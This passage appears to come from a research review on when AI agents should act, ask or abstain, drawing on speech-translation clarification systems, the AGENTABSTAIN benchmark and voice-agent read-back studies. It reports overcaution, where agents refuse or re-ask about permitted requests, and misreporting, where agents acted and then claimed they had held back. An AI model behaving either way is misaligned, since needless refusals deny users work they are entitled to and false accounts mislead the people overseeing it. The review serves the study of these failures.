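Even if the guarantee holds at every step, it weakens over a run. If each step has an error rate of at most α and nothing is known about how the errors depend on each other, the tightest limit on the chance of an error somewhere in T steps is T × α. With α at 5%, the limit is 15% over three stages and 100% over 20 steps, where it guarantees nothing. Keeping the total at 5% over 20 steps would require a limit of 0.25% per step, which would make the sets larger and force the agent to ask more often.

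A developer can avoid adding up these limits by calibrating the whole chain at once. Lin and colleagues cite a method that sets the thresholds for all stages jointly. The clinic could also treat each past call as a single example, from the recording to the correct tool call, and calibrate only the final set of possible tool calls. Dependence between the stages then does no harm, because the examples already include its effects. New calls must still resemble the past ones, so the clinic would have to recalibrate after replacing its recogniser or translator.

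## How well do systems stop and ask in practice?

Agents often fail to stop when they should, and instructions that make them more cautious can also make them stop needlessly. Even when an agent asks the right question, it may misunderstand the answer. Engineers ran into all of these problems in speech translation more than ten years ago.

### Speech translators that questioned the speaker

In the early 2010s, two teams in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built systems that translated spoken English into Iraqi Arabic. When a system suspected an error, it questioned the English speaker before passing on the translation. Ayan, Mandal and colleagues (2013), in *Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?*, describe one that worked as follows:

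1. The recogniser produces a transcript, a confusion network, and measurements of pitch, loudness and timing.
2. One program searches the confusion network for places where the speaker may have used a word outside the recogniser's vocabulary. Another estimates how likely each word is to be wrong.
3. A third program groups neighbouring doubtful words into one segment, because an unknown word often comes out as several wrong ones. A parser then estimates what kind of word belongs there.
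4. The system chooses a question to suit the suspected error.
5. It merges the answer into the original sentence, checks the result again and translates it.

The system plays back a suspected name and asks the speaker to spell it. For other unknown words, it asks for another word or phrase. If the speaker mispronounces "demographics", it asks "collect some what?", and if it can't tell "patients" from "patience", it offers both meanings. Ayan and colleagues note that the usual request to rephrase often fails because speakers don't know which part of the sentence caused the problem.

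When a system asks about a word it misheard, the speaker's answer rarely fits directly in that word's place. In the example behind the paper's title, the recogniser turned "hyperbaric" into "hyper bar ick", and the speaker explained it as "the high pressure chamber". The program matched "the" and "chamber" to the same words in the original question and produced "where is the high pressure chamber".

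In a live test with 121 sentences, the system obtained a correct English version of the problem word or phrase in 88 cases (73%). It then translated 54 of these correctly, 23 partly correctly and 11 wrongly, so more than a third were at least partly wrong even after a successful clarification. Ayan and colleagues don't report how the system would have translated the sentences without asking, so the benefit of the questions is unclear.

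Prasad, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation*, did make that comparison with the other system. They designed 103 utterances to cause seven types of error: unknown names, other unknown words, words with several meanings, words that sound alike, mispronunciations, unfinished sentences and idioms. The first translation conveyed the difficult word or phrase in 13 cases (12.6%), and the final translation did in 48 (46.6%). This took an average of 1.4 rounds of clarification.

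The gains depended on the type of error. For unknown words other than names, the number conveyed rose from 3 to 20 out of 46, but for words that sound alike it rose only from 4 to 5 out of 15. The system identified the exact type of error in only 33% of cases, but in 59% it chose a strategy that could still fix the error, often asking the speaker to rephrase.

The system had nine strategies, and some avoided a question. When a word had several meanings, the system asked only if its sources of evidence didn't agree on one. When the speaker confirmed that an unknown word was a name, the system inserted the recording of that name into the Arabic speech, so nobody had to spell it. The speaker could also say "go ahead" to override a false alarm.

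Every sentence in these two tests contained a deliberate difficulty, so the results don't show how often the systems would interrupt a normal conversation. In another test, Prasad and colleagues' detector for unknown names found about 41% of them, and only 39% of its alerts were correct, which suggests that false alarms could be common.

Bechet, Favre and Rouvier (2015) later reported in *Speech is silver, but silence is golden* that the system Ayan and colleagues had described tended to start too many clarification dialogues, which slowed conversations. Bechet and Favre had helped build that system.

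### Deleting doubtful words instead of asking

Bechet and colleagues proposed asking only about errors that would affect the translation. They also tested deleting doubtful words before translation, which avoids questions entirely. In one example, the recogniser turned "we have to avoid a scandalous issue" into "we have to avoid this candle is issue". Deleting "candle is" leaves "we have to avoid this issue", which loses a detail but makes sense.

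In a test of how much deletion could help, removing every wrong word from the transcripts of 1,879 utterances lowered the translation edit rate (TER) from 13.4% to 9.8%. A real system doesn't know which words are wrong, and the automatic method lowered TER by far less.

They trained two versions of the program that chose what to delete, one to reduce word error rate (WER) and the other to reduce TER. Making either version less strict removed more wrong words but also more correct ones. The version trained on WER improved translation only until it caught about 18% of the wrong words, whereas the version trained on TER still helped at 30%. The two did about equally well when they deleted only the most doubtful segments.

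Bechet and colleagues had no human translations of the test sentences, so they used machine translations of the correct transcripts as references. TER therefore measured how much each translation differed from what the same translator would have produced without recognition errors. This reasonably isolates the harm from recognition errors, but a translation could match its reference perfectly and still be wrong.

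Silent deletion is also risky because it can reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose a clinic patient says "No cancele la cita del doce" (don't cancel the appointment on the 12th) over a poor phone line, and the recogniser assigns low confidence to "no". Deleting that word leaves a fluent instruction to cancel. TER would count only an edit or two, although negation errors are among the most likely to make an agent do the wrong thing.

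Deleting a doubtful date is safer, because the agent can detect that the date is missing and ask for it. A developer could make every deletion visible by replacing the doubtful words with a marker such as "[unclear]". Bechet and colleagues' program used a placeholder when analysing the sentence's grammar, but the translator received the sentence without it.

### Do agents notice when they shouldn't act?

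*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should complete one task in each pair and abstain from the other, which differs in a single detail. To abstain correctly, it must tell the user that it is refusing, point out the problem, or ask about it, without first taking the action in question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

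The tasks cover eight scenarios. In the first five rows of the table, the agent can spot the problem from the request and the list of tools. In the last three, it has to use the tools to find the problem.

| Reason to abstain | Example | Pairs with both tasks right, average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive or delete | 39% |
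| The instructions conflict | Book a flight from Paris on the day the user travels to Paris | 33% |
| The stakes are high and the user may not have considered them | Post the user's salary in the company chat | 36% |
| The tools can't do the job | Convert a file with tools that can only read it | 67% |
| A necessary tool fails | The only tool that can check a fact returns errors | 56% |
| The evidence conflicts | A file is labelled 2024, but the registry lists 2025 | 28% |
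| A risk emerges during the task | A file to be deleted carries a "do not delete" tag | 55% |

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should abstain from. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Opus abstained correctly more often than Gemini, in 79% of cases compared with 65%, but it also abstained needlessly in 19%. Gemini's published scores imply that it abstained needlessly in about 6%.

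Agents did worst when evidence conflicted. This is a concern for agents at the end of a chain, because a conflict between two records may be the only trace of an earlier error. In the three scenarios where the problem emerged during the task, 74% of failures occurred after a tool result had revealed the problem. Agents were no more likely to abstain when the task involved changing data than when it only required a report.

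Some failures did more harm than others. In 17.8% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but didn't tell the user about the problem. In 2.6%, it acted and then said it had held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which would have left the passenger with neither the original flight nor a new one.

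### Are stronger models better at abstaining?

More capable models weren't reliably better at abstaining. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the pass rate rose from 75% to 87% on tasks the agent should complete but fell from 70% to 61% on tasks it should abstain from. On average, a model was slightly less likely to pass one task in a pair if it passed the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone won't teach agents when to stop.

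Their further analysis gives some reason for optimism. It separates how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart, measured by d′, from how readily it acts. A model that can't tell them apart has a d′ of zero. GPT-5.5 distinguished the tasks better than GPT-5, with a d′ of 1.78 compared with 1.39, but it also acted more readily. DeepSeek's newer model acted more readily than its older one without distinguishing the tasks much better. The larger Claude and Gemini models had higher d′ than the smaller ones.

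Differences of a few points between models mean little, because each model attempted each task only once. The requests were also written and free of recognition errors, so the results don't show whether an agent would question a plausible request such as "Cancel the appointment on the 2nd".

### Telling agents to be careful

A developer can easily make an agent more cautious by adding an instruction. Liu and colleagues tried this with three models. Their strict instruction was to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't.

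| Model and instruction | Correct abstention | Needless abstention | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 44% | 5% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict | 75% | 12% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 43% | 8% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strict | 67% | 10% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, none | 79% | 19% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 93% | 41% | 51% |

The instruction helped the two models that had acted too readily, but it made Opus too cautious. Even a milder version, which only allowed the agent to ask or decline, raised Opus's needless abstention to 29%. Developers therefore have to test such an instruction on ordinary requests as well as doubtful ones. The strict version may also work less well outside the eight scenarios, because Liu and colleagues wrote it with them in mind.

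Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found an even larger side effect when they tested written instructions against their software check, which runs outside the language model. They distinguish three reasons to pause, each with its own remedy:

- A specification gap is a missing detail, as when a manager asks for a bonus for Sarah and the company employs two Sarahs. The agent should ask which one.
- A verification gap is a fact the agent can't confirm, such as whether a server has restarted. The agent should make one limited check and hand over to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
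- An authority gap is a missing approval for a serious step, such as a large payment. The agent should describe the step and ask for approval.

The tests used 120 scenarios that called for a pause and 24 that were safe to complete. GPT-4o completed 19 of the safe tasks when its instructions told it not to delay. With a short instruction to avoid guessing and confirm sensitive operations, it completed only one, typically because it asked for confirmation that the user had already given. With the software check, it completed 22. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 7 when told not to delay, 2 with the short instruction and 19 with the software check. But the short instruction made both Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini safer without reducing the number of safe tasks they completed.

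The software may not have caused all of the recovery. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian added it, they also told the agent not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That instruction alone might have prevented many of the repeated questions, but they didn't test the instruction without the software.

The experiment also didn't fully test what should happen after a pause. The proposal allows one limited check before a handover to a person, but the software could check a server's status up to five times. The scores measured whether the agent paused or acted and whether it gave a specific reason for pausing, but not whether a question, a further check or a handover then led to the right result.

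### Spelling and reading back on the telephone

Voice agents have to correct errors through the same channel that caused them. Ray and Barres let agents decide when to ask for a spelling or read a value back, and recorded how often the agents checked correct values and how often they checked incorrect ones.

| Agent | First value wrong | Wrong values checked | Right values checked | Checked errors corrected |
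|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning setting | 69% | 66% | 50% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 65% | 64% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok Voice | 42% | 94% | 96% | 24% |

The GPT and Gemini agents checked wrong values somewhat more often than right ones, so they could detect their own likely errors to some degree. Grok checked almost everything. For each agent, checking led to the correction of only about 18–24% of all wrong values. Grok did no better despite its extra checks, because it corrected a smaller share of the errors it checked.

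The agents adapted only partly to the difficulty of a call. They all checked more often when a value was difficult or unfamiliar, but only Grok checked more often when the call was noisy. None checked more often when the caller had the voice it handled worst.

Ray and Barres then gave the agents a fixed procedure: ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct it, and confirm it before saving it. The share of tasks completed under all three sound conditions rose from 14–41% to 37–54%. The procedure added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. It also narrowed the differences between the agents, which suggests that they were better at following a procedure than at deciding when to use one.

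Reading a value back can itself introduce an error. *EVA-Bench* includes a case in which the voice agent Ultravox-Realtime read the confirmation code ZKLX8E aloud as ZKLXIE. A careful caller might then correct a record that was already right. Ray and Barres found clear speech defects in 2–4% of the agents' utterances, but their scores don't include any harm the defects would cause.

Software can help if it can check a value independently. In calls that required several details, validating each one and letting the agent retry raised the share of calls with every detail right from 64% to 82%. A clinic could check a patient's date of birth against its records this way, but it has no record of which appointment the patient wants to cancel.

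Logs from telephone and retail companies show similar problems. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that voice agents often misheard phone numbers even when callers gave them in the requested format. The agents then repeated their prompts, and more callers ended up speaking to a human agent. The voice agents still got some names wrong after callers spelled them out.

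### When questions become noise

Frequent questions can make people answer less carefully. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which proposes sorting an agent's actions into those to carry out, ask about or refuse, cites human factors research on the risks of alarm fatigue and automation bias. Alarm fatigue sets in when people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention, and automation bias is a tendency to trust whatever the machine proposes.

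Test results can make an agent's questions look more useful than they would be in normal use, where most requests are fine. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests call for a pause. At the rates in Liu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 would pause correctly about 40 times and needlessly about 179 times. With the strict instruction, it would pause correctly about 46 times and needlessly about 387 times. Each additional problem caught would bring about 30 more needless interruptions, so the strict instruction is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least 30 times as bad as an interruption.

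Confirming every action can catch fewer errors than asking selectively. Suppose the clinic's agent has the wrong date in 50 of 1,000 requests, and the 100 most doubtful requests include 35 of the errors. If it asks only about those 100, and patients notice a wrong date 90% of the time, they will catch about 32 errors. If it asks about all 1,000 and they stay as attentive, they will catch 45. But if the constant questions make them notice only half of the wrong dates, they will catch 25. In this example, asking about every request is better only if patients still notice more than 63% of the errors.

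Researchers have begun to measure and limit unnecessary questions. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing information, flags an agent that repeats a question, asks for something the user has already provided, or asks many questions for little improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds a component that asks a question only when the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. In its main example, the agent asks after a tool call fails, but the clinic's wrong cancellation didn't cause a failed call.

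Simulated users make it hard to find when people stop paying attention to an agent's questions. Ray and Barres's simulated caller cooperates no matter how often the agent asks. In Liu and colleagues' test, the task ends when the agent asks, so no user has to answer. Measuring the effect of repeated questions would require real people who use the same agent many times, with occasional errors for them to notice.
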